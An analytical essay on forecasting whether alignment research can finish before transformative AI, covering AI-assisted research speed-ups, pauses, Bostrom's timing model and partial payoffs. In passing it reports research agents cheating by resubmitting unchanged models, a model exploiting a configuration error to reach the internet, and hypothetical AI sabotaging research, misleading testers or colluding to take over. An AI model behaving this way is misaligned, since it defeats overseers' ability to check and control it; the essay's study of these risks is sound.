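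The agents did all the engineering, including literature reviews, hundreds of experiments and repairs to faulty computing environments. But the reviewers gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents began with sensible hypotheses similar to the researchers' own, then abandoned the most ambitious ones after small, weak tests. One had planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on a method after five. When AI reviewers criticised the research design, the agents added caveats to their claims instead of changing the approach. Both agents left more than half of their budget for model fees unspent.

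The study is small, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the papers. Repeating one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol reproduced nearly all the same failures, so the choice of model probably doesn't explain them. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test some of the newer models released since. Such progress is also hard to predict. Before the experiment, nine of the eleven collaborators who answered the question expected the agents to get stuck on engineering errors they couldn't resolve, but this didn't happen.

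A more recent paper, *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), found that people are still pivotal when agents create benchmarks, particularly for coming up with ideas. This seriously limits Chen and colleagues' approach, because their agents can't start until somebody has built a benchmark for the problem. In *Three types of automated alignment work*, Cotton-Barratt (2026) classes benchmark design as conceptual research because it requires judging what alignment means. He expects AI to automate such work later than experiments, because conceptual research has no verifiable signs of progress.

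In March, David Africa, one of the reviewers in the study by Kirgis and colleagues, predicted in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (Africa, 2026) that AI would almost completely automate well-specified technical work within 6 to 12 months. He expected it to automate mathematical and theoretical work about 6 to 12 months later than machine-learning experiments. AI would help researchers turn a vague worry into a precise question perhaps twice as fast, with no larger jump within 18 months. Strategic judgement, such as deciding which research directions matter, would probably be automated last. These are one researcher's estimates, but the later results fit them fairly well.

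The bottleneck formula can combine several kinds of work. To find the overall speed-up, the planner divides each kind of work's share of the program's time by its speed-up, adds the results and takes the reciprocal of the total. The next table uses Africa's factor of two for formulating questions and assumes no speed-up for strategic judgement. The factor of ten for technical work and the three mixes of work are invented for illustration.

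| Type of program | Technical work, 10 times as fast | Formulating questions, 2 times as fast | Strategic judgement, no faster | Overall speed | In-time probability with a 2-year window |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly experimental | 80% | 10% | 10% | 4.3 | 45% |
| Mixed | 40% | 30% | 30% | 2.0 | 30% |
| Mainly theoretical | 10% | 45% | 45% | 1.5 | 27% |

All three programs need 16 research-years, and each would have a 25% chance of finishing in time without AI help. On these assumptions, AI help nearly doubles the experimental program's chance but hardly changes the theoretical program's. Research into how a self-modifying mind keeps its goals stable resembles the theoretical program. Reverse-engineering neural networks is closer to the experimental one, though researchers still have to decide what would count as understanding a network.

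### How long the window might last

The chance of finishing in time depends as much on the length of the window as on the speed-up, and nobody has observed a full window yet. The window is likely to be short, according to an earlier essay on automating alignment research, because AI will probably become useful for alignment and capabilities research at about the same time. By the time AI speeds up alignment research more than threefold, the essay argues, superintelligence will be only months or years away. With a threefold speed-up, a program with a six-month window gains one research-year and has a 27% chance of finishing in time.

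A lot of alignment research could still be done in a short time. The same essay considers a developer that stops advancing capabilities and runs many copies of its existing model on alignment instead. In its example, each month produces as much work as 15,000 researchers would in 15 months, or nearly 19,000 person-years. All alignment research so far is roughly estimated at 10,000 person-years. However, the calculation depends on how much text a model has to generate to match one second of a researcher's work, and the essay describes that number as more or less made up.

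Even if the guess is right, much of this labour would not help a program with many serial steps. The model thinks about 15 times as fast as a person, so a month of its work gives the program at most 15 months of serial progress. That is a gain of 1.2 research-years, which raises the probability of finishing in time from 25% to 28%. According to the essay, progress could also be much slower if people have to supervise the work.

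The length of the window depends on how fast capabilities research goes once AI is doing much of it. If shortages of chips, power or new ideas slow it down, alignment researchers have longer to use AI that is already helpful. A forecaster who doubts that AI can set off a self-sustaining acceleration should therefore assume a longer window. The median Metaculus forecast for the gap between weakly general AI and superintelligence is 28 months, and the lower quartile is 8 months. If AI made alignment research three times as fast, the program would have a 37% chance of finishing in time with a 28-month window and a 28% chance with an 8-month window. These window lengths are only rough guides, because neither milestone exactly matches the start or end of the window.

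Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher by training who now works at Anthropic, thinks that AI capable of escaping human control would also be capable of alignment research at the level of the best human experts. Somebody would then probably have such AI for a while before losing control of it, though the argument doesn't establish for how long. In *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment*, he distinguishes whether people could do enough automated research from whether they could automate it safely.

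### Whether automation can succeed

Carlsmith thinks people have "a real shot" at automating alignment research safely. He expects this to be easier than aligning a superintelligence directly, because the first automated researchers need only match the best human experts. He also lists many ways the attempt could fail, each of which changes a different part of the calculation.

| How automation could fail | Effect on the calculation |
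|---|---|
| AI can't do expert-level alignment research in time | Little or no speed-up |
| There is too little training data, or developers put too little effort into making AI good at alignment research | Smaller speed-up |
| Nobody can reliably tell good AI-produced research from bad | Some results that look finished are wrong |
| AI secretly pursues its own goals and sabotages or withholds research | Smaller speed-up, or wrong results |
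| Too little time is left | Shorter window |
| Developers provide too little computing power, money or staff | Smaller speed-up |
| No amount of expert-level research is enough | Lower chance that the program can ever succeed |

He is most optimistic about empirical research. People have a good record of judging work in physics and biology, where they can test predictions, and he thinks much alignment research resembles that work. They have a weaker record in philosophy and other fields where they can judge an idea only by thinking and arguing about it. He expects safe superintelligence to require some of this kind of conceptual research, but he is cautiously optimistic that people can build trustworthy AI researchers without major conceptual advances. These AIs could then run huge numbers of experiments on how to check AI's work, including its conceptual work.

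Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, doesn't think the field is ready to align systems smarter than people, according to Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*. He hopes to first build a model that is as good at alignment research as his colleagues and that they trust more than themselves to do it well. Leike has detailed knowledge of unreleased models, but his employer is committed to building increasingly capable AI.

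A reader of Carlsmith's essay *Can we safely automate alignment research* replied that capabilities research may be easier to automate. A company can eventually judge its progress on capabilities by revenue and try again after a failure, whereas alignment researchers have to rely on human judgement, which may be wrong, and may not get a second attempt. Chen and colleagues raise a related concern about their own method, which is that some serious failures may appear only after an AI has worked on a task for days, so researchers would need many long runs to detect them. Alignment research would then improve more slowly than capabilities research, where feedback is easier to get.

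This is a strong objection to assuming the same speed-up for both, but it doesn't rule out Carlsmith's proposed route, which depends on whether experiments can show how to check conceptual work. Someone who believes alignment mainly needs new theory has good reason to expect a smaller speed-up than he does.

### When nobody can check the answer

A program that finishes with AI's help may have produced a wrong answer. Bowkis, Buhl and two colleagues, all at the UK government's AI Security Institute, argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that this could happen even if the AI isn't trying to deceive anyone. They are concerned about tasks that have no clear test of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. One such task is deciding whether good behaviour in experiments means that a much more capable system will be safe.

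Training makes errors in AI's alignment research harder to catch, because it rewards AI for research that people approve of. The errors that remain are mostly ones people tend to miss. AI also makes mistakes that no human researcher would make, so reviewers may not think to look for them. Later experiments would reveal such errors in most sciences, but in alignment the first clear sign could be a dangerous system that developers have already released, believing it was safe.

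Bowkis and colleagues also worry about how people combine the evidence. Suppose three studies each have a 20% chance of missing a fatal flaw. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three miss it is 0.8%. If copies of one model carried out all three and share the same blind spot, the chance could be close to 20%. A developer who assumed independence would underestimate the risk by a factor of nearly 25, even though each study's stated uncertainty was correct.

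Evidence is mixed on whether AI can catch cheating in its own research. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, a monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping for a lucky score, and none of the methods the researchers reported came from cheating. But the researchers note that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection. *Aligning Autoresearch* tested whether research agents could locate this sort of cheating and found that they couldn't do it well enough. For now, a planner should count human checking as one of the slow steps.

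The chance of a wrong answer also belongs in the final estimate. With k = 5 and L = 2, the illustrative program has a 50% chance of appearing to finish in time. In 21 of those 50 percentage points, it finishes before the speed-up window opens, so it doesn't rely on the faster research. In the other 29, at least some of its work comes from the window. If results that depend on this work have a 70% chance of being correct, the chance of a correct result in time is

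21% + (70% × 29%) = 41%.

The remaining 9% is the chance that the program delivers a wrong result that everyone believes is correct. That may be worse than not finishing, because developers who know they have no solution can still hold back, while those who trust a false one may go ahead. A planner should therefore report the 9% separately from the chance of not finishing.

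## Pauses and slowdowns

A pause gives the program more years to work by delaying transformative AI while alignment research continues, whereas AI help increases how much research the program completes each year. OpenAI and Anthropic each paused part of their work for days or weeks in 2026, and others have proposed delays of up to ten years.

### A pause as a later deadline

Suppose AI progress stops completely for d years and then resumes exactly where it left off. By year t, developers have made only t − d years of progress. If the pause ends before the program finishes in year t, the in-time probability rises from S(t) to

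S(t − d).

With a two-year pause, the 16-year program's chance of finishing before transformative AI arrives is the value of the survival function at year 14. With the constant hazard, that is 0.5^(14/8), or 30%, compared with 25% without a pause. The next table adds a ten-year pause and two other survival curves with the same 8-year median.

| Hazard | No pause | Two-year pause | Ten-year pause |
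|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 25% | 30% | 59% |
| Unknown, b/(b + t) with b = 8 | 33% | 36% | 57% |
| Rising | 6% | 12% | 68% |

A two-year pause nearly doubles the program's chance of finishing first under the rising hazard, because transformative AI that has not arrived by year 14 on that curve has an almost even chance of arriving in the next two years. The corresponding chance on the b/(b + t) curve is 8%. A ten-year pause gives similar results on all three curves, so knowing which curve is right matters less to a planner who expects a long pause.

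These figures assume the pause is certain. If it isn't, the planner multiplies the gain by the chance that the pause happens. Under the constant hazard, a 20% chance of a two-year pause adds about 1 percentage point, and a 20% chance of a ten-year pause adds about 7. The adjustment applies only to AI forecasts that leave out pauses.

The start date of a two-year pause makes no difference to the 16-year program as long as the pause ends by year 16, because developers make 14 years of progress by then either way. But a pause can begin only if AI has not yet arrived, so the planner needs the chance of a pause given that condition. Suppose a forecaster gives an overall 10% chance that a two-year pause begins in year 10. There is a 42% chance that AI has not arrived by then, so the conditional chance of a pause is 24%. The pause therefore adds 1.1 percentage points to the program's chance of finishing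 in time, instead of the 0.5 points implied by the 10% figure. A program that needs 4 years gains nothing from such a pause, because it has already finished.

### Stopping training, slowing the frontier and delaying deployment

A complete stop in AI progress delays the arrival of transformative AI by the length of the stop. If progress instead continues at a fraction g of its normal speed for D years, the delay is (1 − g) × D years. Four years at half speed therefore delay arrival as much as a two-year stop.

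Many people who want to "pace" AI mainly want to prevent an acceleration. Daniel Eth, whom the blogger thezvi quotes in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, compares a pause to stepping on the brakes, and pacing to not attaching a rocket engine to the car. Pacing can help a slow program more than a short pause does. Under the rising hazard, a policy that keeps the hazard from rising after year 4 increases the 16-year program's chance of finishing in time from 6% to 30%, although AI progress never stops. A two-year pause increases it only to 12%.

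Delaying deployment means keeping a finished model from the public. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical post on a personal blog, reports Amodei's statement that Anthropic held back its model Mythos from February to June 2026. Such a delay gives extra time to a program that produces something developers can apply to a finished model, such as a test for deception. It doesn't postpone the deadline if the danger is a system that could seize control from inside the company.

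Restrictions on internal use of new models fall in between. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic plans to keep each new frontier model out of capabilities research for its first two weeks, and wants Congress to impose a wait of 60 to 90 days on every leading developer. If developers produced a new generation every six months, a 60-day wait would lengthen each cycle by at most a third. They would make at least 12 years' worth of progress in 16 years, so the program's chance of finishing in time would be at most 35%. That is higher than with a single two-year pause, but the real effect would be smaller because staff could keep working with older models during the wait.

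### How a pause can gain less than its length

The calculation so far assumes that the program continues at today's speed during a pause. If research instead runs at v times that speed during a pause of d years, the program completes v × d research-years while AI development is paused, and its chance of finishing in time is S(16 − v × d). The next table applies this formula to a two-year pause under the constant hazard.

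| The program during the pause | Research-years completed | In-time probability |
|---|---|---|
| Stops as well | 0 | 25% |
| Half speed, because it loses access to experiments | 1 | 27% |
| Today's speed | 2 | 30% |
| 1.5 times as fast, with staff from capabilities teams | 3 | 32% |
| 5 times as fast, with AI help | 10 | 59% |

A pause in AI development gains no time for the alignment program if it also stops the program, because it delays the program's completion and the arrival of transformative AI equally. If AI makes alignment research five times faster, a two-year pause that lets the research continue allows as much work as ten years at today's speed. How the rules treat alignment research can therefore matter more than how long the pause lasts.

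The first option in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August, is a mandatory temporary pause on improving frontier models, including those that companies use only internally. One way to enforce it would be to make companies spend all their computing power on running models, which would leave none for training. Alignment researchers could still get help from existing models. A strict version would stop any experiment that requires training a model, but it would not delay a program that is waiting for children to grow up.

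AI help also makes late pauses more valuable. Suppose AI makes research three times as fast in the last year before transformative AI arrives, and the program has a 30% chance of finishing in time without a pause. A two-year pause today raises this chance to 35%, while the same pause during that last year raises it to 50%, because the researchers then have three years of AI help instead of one. If the late pause also bars them from using the new models, the chance is only 35%.

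A pause helps less if progress is faster afterwards. Companies might keep buying chips and improving algorithms during the pause, then train a much larger model as soon as it ends. For the 16-year program, a two-year pause would have no benefit if the hazard averaged 14% higher over the remaining 14 years. To cancel the benefit of a ten-year pause, the hazard would have to average 2.7 times as high over the remaining six years.

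Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, give a reason to include chips in a pause. Since 2019, computing power and the length of tasks AI can complete have both grown at constant rates. Their model implies that growth in task length is proportional to growth in computing power. Under OpenAI's projections of its computing power, AI would reach month-long tasks at 80% reliability seven years later than if the trend in task length continued. If they are right, limits on computing power could delay AI substantially, and a pause that let chips accumulate would lose much of its effect. But their model rules out acceleration driven by software alone. If AI can improve its own algorithms without more chips, limits on chips would delay it less.

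A pause may also come too late. In November, the AI Futures Project published a forecast update titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". If that forecast is right, a treaty that takes until 2029 to negotiate could take effect after the point of no return.

A pause can also come too early. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* warns that people may decide an early pause was pointless and refuse a later one. For example, if there were a 20% chance of a later ten-year pause, an early two-year pause that cut this chance below about 5% would leave the 16-year program worse off.

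### The pauses of 2026

The actual pauses were far shorter than those in the calculations. OpenAI suspended work on its most capable models in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to reach the internet. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* reports that training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. OpenAI had also stopped using its frontier models internally, so any alignment researchers there who relied on them lost that help.

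Anthropic's pause was longer and narrower. In an essay of 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of training and gives a model its basic abilities. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage that attributes the delay to higher standards of security and alignment, not to any incident. *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026) reports that dozens of engineers have moved from capabilities to safety and security work, and that more than 100 other employees are following. Smaller-scale research continues and will make up for part of the delay. Amodei will extend the pause if security has not improved enough by January.

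Even if Anthropic's pause delayed transformative AI by the full six weeks, it would raise the 16-year program's chance of finishing in time by only a quarter of a percentage point. The staff transfers could matter more, because they may speed up alignment research long after January.

One company's pause also can't delay AI's arrival by more than its lead over its rivals. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He puts their lead over Chinese models at no more than 6 to 12 months in most cases. If Chinese developers kept going and were able to reach transformative AI, a two-year pause by every American company would delay its arrival by at most a year. The program's chance would then rise to 26% or 27% instead of 30%.

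Outsiders can't easily check that a pause is real. The blog Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic is the only source for both the original November date and the delay. Tech Trenches still believes there was a real delay, because Anthropic had mentioned one of more than a month in its share prospectus in October, where a false statement carries legal risk. Anthropic said in June that a global pause would need a credible way to show that the leading companies had slowed down, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*.

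### What people have proposed

Company leaders now support a slower pace in principle. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slowdown within nine hours on 12 September. Amodei's essay that month, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, asked for a year or two.

In July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, asking the US government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination, according to the think tank IFP. Pacing of this kind has no fixed length, and it would be most useful for keeping the hazard from rising.

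The longest delay is in *AI 2040*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in July, in which the American and Chinese governments postpone superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* describes the mechanism as a verified slowdown, in which companies in several countries advance slowly and openly instead of racing in secret. The project presents the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction. The project gives it a 5% to 20% chance of happening, according to Rodriguez and Cox (2026), who summarise an interview with Kokotajlo for the 80,000 Hours Podcast.

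The next table shows how much each delay would help the 16-year program under the constant hazard, assuming the delay postpones AI's arrival by its full length and the program continues at today's speed.

| Delay | Length | In-time probability if it happens |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, September 2026 | 11 days | 25.1% |
| Anthropic, from November 2026 | 6 weeks | 25.3% |
| Amodei's September proposal | 1 to 2 years | 27% to 30% |
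| *AI 2040* | 10 years | 59% |

If the ten-year plan has a 5% to 20% chance of happening, it raises the program's chance of finishing in time to between 27% and 32%. A pause that was certain to happen would have the same effect if it lasted between nine months and three years. An unlikely long pause can therefore deserve as much of a planner's attention as a likely short one.

The political evidence doesn't yet justify a high probability for either a pause or a slowdown. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) lists competition, profit and opposition from President Trump as obstacles to a coordinated slowdown. Public pressure is growing, and *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports the launch of Team Human, a movement that demands an international agreement to slow AI down. But when officials met the signatories of the White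 House's voluntary AI accord on 3 December, they set dates for auditors and internal controls, and CNA's report on the meeting, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), mentions no slowdown.

Some critics doubt that the companies' behaviour makes a slowdown more likely. Anthropic tries to stay at the frontier so that its safety practices will influence its rivals. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi objects that this also encourages the rivals to race towards superintelligence, and that the influence does not justify the racing if the practices are inadequate.

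### Bostrom's model of the best delay

A longer pause always helps the program, but it also postpones any benefits from AI. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom weighs these effects by modeling which launch date would give people alive today the most years of life. Launching superintelligence might kill everyone, and safety work steadily reduces that risk. But during the wait, about 170,000 people die every day of disease, ageing and other causes that superintelligence might prevent.

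Bostrom assumes that people have 40 years left on average. After a successful launch they would have 1,400, which is how long people would live on average if they kept the death rate of healthy 20-year-olds. The yearly risks of death before and after a launch are therefore m₀ = 1/40 and m₁ = 1/1,400. If safety work reduces the risk of catastrophe at a continuous rate k, the best time to launch is when that risk has fallen to

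(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + k).

At that point, the deaths during a slightly longer wait equal the lives that the extra safety work would save. If the risk falls by 10% a year, k is 0.105 and the threshold is 19%. A risk that starts at 50% takes 9.4 years to fall that far. The next table gives Bostrom's results for other cases.

| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk of 20% | Starting risk of 50% | Starting risk of 80% |
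|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The longest waits come at intermediate to slow rates of safety progress. If progress is very slow, people die during the wait while the risk hardly changes. Very fast progress soon makes the risk so low that waiting longer gains little.

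The model assumes smooth progress, which doesn't fit a program that delivers nothing until it is finished. Suppose instead that the risk stays the same for 16 years and then drops to zero when the program succeeds. With Bostrom's life expectancies, waiting the full 16 years would be better for people alive today than launching now if an immediate launch had more than a 32% chance of killing everyone. Waiting only eight years would not reduce the risk, and more people would die before the launch.

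### The case for pausing late

Bostrom expects safety work to be most productive just after developers have built a system capable of AGI and before they deploy it widely. Researchers could then test the real system under controlled conditions and use its abilities to speed up their work. In one of his scenarios, AGI is five years away and the risk falls by 5% a year until it arrives. The risk then falls at a rate of 70% a year for 0.3 years and 25% a year for the next year, and more slowly after that.

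If the risk is 50% today, it falls to 39% by the time AGI becomes possible, to 27% within another four months, and to 20% a year after that. The best pause lasts 1.3 years, exactly as long as the period of fast progress. This result depends on rates that Bostrom assumed rather than measured.

In a version with safety tests, developers launch early if the system passes and keep working if it fails. When the starting risk is unknown, testing lengthens the average wait in the same scenario from 1.3 to 3.2 years and reduces the average risk at launch from 20% to 17%.

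A pause of 1.3 years only slightly helps a program with many serial steps. At today's research speed, it raises the 16-year program's chance of finishing before transformative AI arrives from 25% to 28%. If AI made the research five times as fast during the pause, the chance would be 44%, but if AI could speed up only half of the work, it would be 30%.

In Bostrom's model, reaching AGI sooner can be better because the fast period of safety work starts earlier. With a 50% risk in the scenario above, the best plan would be to have AGI immediately, pause for 1.3 years and launch 3.7 years earlier than otherwise. If AI arrived that much earlier in the illustrative example, the program's chance of finishing in time would fall to 18%. The argument for speed therefore depends on whether researchers can do the most important safety work quickly once they have the real system.

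Bostrom prefers a pause in which the leading developer uses up its lead. Such a pause needs no new regulator and ends when a competitor catches up, but he estimates that current leads last only a few months. A government moratorium could last longer, though it might move the work into military projects or become permanent. An international ban would leave fewer places to continue the work, but enforcing it could require dangerous concentrations of power. He warns that a badly designed pause could be worse than none, and says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

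### Whom the model counts

Bostrom's short delays depend on counting only people alive today, which philosophers call a person-affecting view. He leaves the interests of future generations for later work. By the same method, the best delay is much longer for someone who cares only about humanity's survival, because deaths from old age don't threaten the species. Suppose the risk of extinction from causes other than AI is 0.1% a year. With a 50% risk from AI that falls by 10% a year, the best delay is about 38 years instead of 9.4. That would be more than enough time for the 16-year program to finish.

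The highest acceptable risk for an immediate launch, compared with never launching, also depends on the expected gain in lifespan. It would fall from 97% to 33% if superintelligence extended people's remaining lives only from 40 to 60 years. The paper on Bostrom's website calls it "clear" that developing superintelligence reasonably soon would raise our life expectancy, while the version on an online forum calls this only "plausible". The weaker claim is better supported because nobody knows whether superintelligence would stop people from ageing.

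In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom strongly objects to Bostrom leaving out future generations. He accepts that Bostrom states this limit openly, but thinks that doing so lets Bostrom avoid responsibility for a reckless conclusion that policymakers might take literally. Including future generations can lengthen the best delay fourfold, so a policymaker who used the published figures uncorrected would make a serious mistake.

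Haggstrom also argues that the model takes no account of what people want. He doubts that most people would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. Bostrom partly allows for such caution by giving later years of life less value than earlier ones. In a version where life after a successful launch is twice as good, this discounting lengthens the best delay from 6.7 to 8.4 years when the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year. But the calculation still includes only the length and quality of people's own lives, not their wish for humanity to continue.

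Haggstrom also thinks a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone builds superintelligence, and he criticises Bostrom for not discussing this at all. Bostrom's own results give some support to asking people, because he finds that the old and the sick should generally prefer an earlier launch than the young and healthy, so no single date would be best for everyone.

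## What partial or late results are worth

The illustrative program's payoff has so far been binary, with full value if it finishes in time and none otherwise. In Bostrom's model the payoff is graded. Every year of safety work reduces risk by some amount, so whatever the researchers have achieved by the time AI arrives is worth part of the full value. For a slow program, the choice between these payoffs can change the estimate more than the choice of AI forecast does.

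### Adding up the milestones

Suppose a program reaches its first milestone in year t₁, its second in year t₂ and so on, and each one adds some value (v₁, v₂, …) to what the program has already produced. The program gains v₁ only if AI has not arrived by year t₁, which has probability S(t₁). The expected value of the whole program is therefore

v₁ × S(t₁) + v₂ × S(t₂) + … + vₙ × S(tₙ).

The milestones are closely linked, since AI arriving in year 5 rules out every later one. The sum is still exact, because expected values add even when outcomes depend on each other. A binary payoff is the special case with a single milestone at the end. If a milestone's date is uncertain, the planner replaces S(t) with the probability that the researchers reach it before AI arrives, which also accounts for the chance that they never reach it.

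If the 16-year program delivers a quarter of its value every four years, the constant hazard gives

25% × (0.71 + 0.50 + 0.35 + 0.25) = 0.45.

The program keeps 45% of its full value on average, compared with 25% under a binary payoff. If the value grows continuously in proportion to progress, the sum becomes the average of the survival function over the 16 years:

(1/16) × ∫ S(t) dt, from t = 0 to 16, which is 0.54.

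The gap between 0.45 and 0.54 comes from work that transformative AI interrupts between milestones. Researchers can narrow it by releasing results more often.

Many programs fall between the two extremes and have an S-shaped payoff. Their early work lays foundations that nobody can use yet, most of the value appears over a few productive years, and the final refinements add little. In the next table, the program is worth nothing until year 8. After that, it is worth a fraction 3u² − 2u³ of its total value, where u is the completed share of the second half. This fraction rises fastest in year 12.

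| Payoff | Rising hazard | Constant hazard | Heavy tail, b/(b + t) with b = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| S-shaped, steepest in year 12 | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| Four equal milestones | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| Proportional to progress | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.55 |

Under a binary payoff, the program keeps more than five times as much of its value with the heavy tail as with the rising hazard. Under a proportional payoff, it keeps almost the same share with all three forecasts. The forecasts share a median of 8 years, halfway through the program. With the rising hazard, AI is less likely to have arrived before then and more likely to have arrived afterwards, so the differences nearly cancel. Switching from the binary to the proportional payoff raises the share of value kept by 22 to 46 percentage points, depending on the forecast. A planner with limited time should therefore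 usually decide which payoff applies before refining the tail of the forecast.

When most of the value appears matters more than how suddenly it appears. If the same S-shaped curve covers the whole program, so that it is steepest in year 8 instead of year 12, the program keeps 52% or 53% of its value under all three forecasts, nearly the same as with steady progress.

A graded payoff also makes short delays to AI more useful. A two-year pause starting today raises the binary program's chance of success from 25% to 30%. But it raises the share the proportional program keeps from 54% to 63%, because every later milestone benefits.

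Researchers can sometimes restructure a program to deliver part of its value earlier. Suppose that producing a usable tool at the halfway point, worth half the program's value, would lengthen the whole program from 16 years to 18. With the constant hazard, the expected value would be half of S(9) plus half of S(18), or 0.33, compared with 0.25 for a program that delivers everything in year 16. Producing the tool is worthwhile even though it makes the program less likely to finish in time.

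### One critical try or many corrections

Whether alignment research is all-or-nothing depends partly on whether people can learn from failures. For most of the 2010s, many people working on AI thought alignment might have to succeed on the first attempt. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* describes how that expectation has weakened. Yudkowsky still fears that there won't be enough time to try, fail and improve before AGI. He thinks a method that works on today's models is worth little unless it also works on the first system able to take over.

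Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who used to work at the safety organisations FAR.AI and Redwood Research, takes the opposite view. He left his safety job in December because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. He believes developers can fail at alignment many times and still recover, because no new model will suddenly gain a decisive advantage over everyone else. New models need a lot of capital, they improve fairly slowly during training, and progress has been very smooth so far. If he is right, each improvement in safety has value as soon as developers adopt it.

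Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* fits this view. It proposes that, even without a solution to alignment, developers make a top priority of safeguards that let them detect and correct a misaligned model. Cold Takes' *High-level hopes for AI alignment* likewise rejects the idea that humanity is doomed if transformative AI arrives before anyone knows how to align it.

This optimism is based on experience with models that people can still check. Leike told Transformer that researchers are doing alignment "on easy mode" because their models aren't really superhuman yet, and Greenblatt expects many methods to start failing once models are far beyond human ability. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, explains the difficulty in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*. When a person can read what a model did and recognise a fault, researchers can correct it and test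 again. A system smarter than its overseers could do things too complicated for them to judge, so they wouldn't know whether a correction had worked. Developers would then need a training process they trust in advance.

Hubinger proposes practising beforehand on "model organisms", models that researchers deliberately misalign in a known way so that they can measure whether a treatment works. These experiments are useful before the wider program is complete because they can also produce evidence that persuades others to invest in safety. But their main benefit depends on whether the lessons carry over to systems nobody can check. This suggests that value follows an S-shaped curve, in which early results help a little and value rises steeply once researchers can predict how a training process will turn out.

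*On "first critical tries" in AI alignment* defines the decisive moment more exactly as the "first critical try", when an AI system or group of systems first becomes able to disempower humanity if it tries. From then on, people's safety depends on what these systems choose to do. The essay points out that researchers can still learn from smaller failures before that date, for instance by catching an AI in a failed takeover attempt. Engineers landed people on the Moon at the first attempt because they had learned enough from tests with lower stakes. It is unclear whether tests on weaker AI are similar enough to the real case, especially if the AI is trying to mislead the testers.

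The essay also gives reason to doubt that the deadline is fixed. A single system may never be able to take over if power stays widely distributed and defences keep improving. Groups of systems are harder to guard against, because people will probably rely on some AI systems to restrain others, and the systems might cooperate instead. Research on preventing such cooperation could postpone the first critical try, though it wouldn't fix any system's goals. In the calculation, this kind of partial result moves T later for every other program, as a pause does.

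A result that comes too late for one AI system might still be in time for the next, since developers could later build a more powerful system and face another critical try. In the discussion of *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* (Nesov, 2025), David Manheim says he thinks many years could pass between early AGI and superintelligence, and that aligning the first doesn't necessarily solve the problems of the second.

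If results would still be useful after the forecast event, the estimate should include the value of finishing late. If the 16-year program keeps half its value when it finishes up to two years late, its expected value under the constant hazard is half of S(16) plus half of S(14), or 0.27 of its full value instead of 0.25. A planner who has already moved T to the last useful moment would count the late value twice by adding it here.

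### Parts that are useless alone

Some research is of little use until it is finished. An incomplete proof guarantees nothing, and a secure computer with one unprotected entrance may be no harder to break into than a computer with ten. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* instead compares most AI safety work to nuclear safety, air safety and fault-tolerant computing, where engineers add layers of precaution and patch the remaining holes. It names cryptography as one of the few fields where safety can depend on a single hard discovery, but doesn't rule out that alignment is another.

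We can use simple arithmetic to see when part of a research program is worth having without the rest. Suppose two independent problems could each cause a catastrophe, and research can completely solve either one.

| Chance that each unsolved problem causes catastrophe | Survival if neither is solved | Survival if one is solved | Survival if both are solved | Share of the total gain from the first solution |
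|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 64% | 80% | 100% | 44% |
| 50% | 25% | 50% | 100% | 33% |
| 90% | 1% | 10% | 100% | 9% |

If each problem is only moderately dangerous, solving one of them brings almost half of the benefit, so the benefit is close to proportional to the number of problems solved. If each is nearly certain to be fatal, solving only one achieves little, and the benefit is close to all-or-nothing. Two people can therefore agree about what a research program will produce but disagree about its value, because they disagree about how dangerous the other unsolved problems are.

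Hubinger's estimates imply that solving one alignment problem is valuable even if another remains unsolved. In early 2024 he gave a 10% to 15% chance of catastrophe from training that accidentally selects a misaligned persona, and 20% to 25% from training AI to pursue goals in the world over long periods. If we take the middle of each range and treat the two risks as independent, the chance of survival is 68% with neither problem solved, 78% with only the persona problem solved, and 88% with only the other solved. He still considers the second problem more worrying, and developers have hardly begun the kind of training that would cause it.

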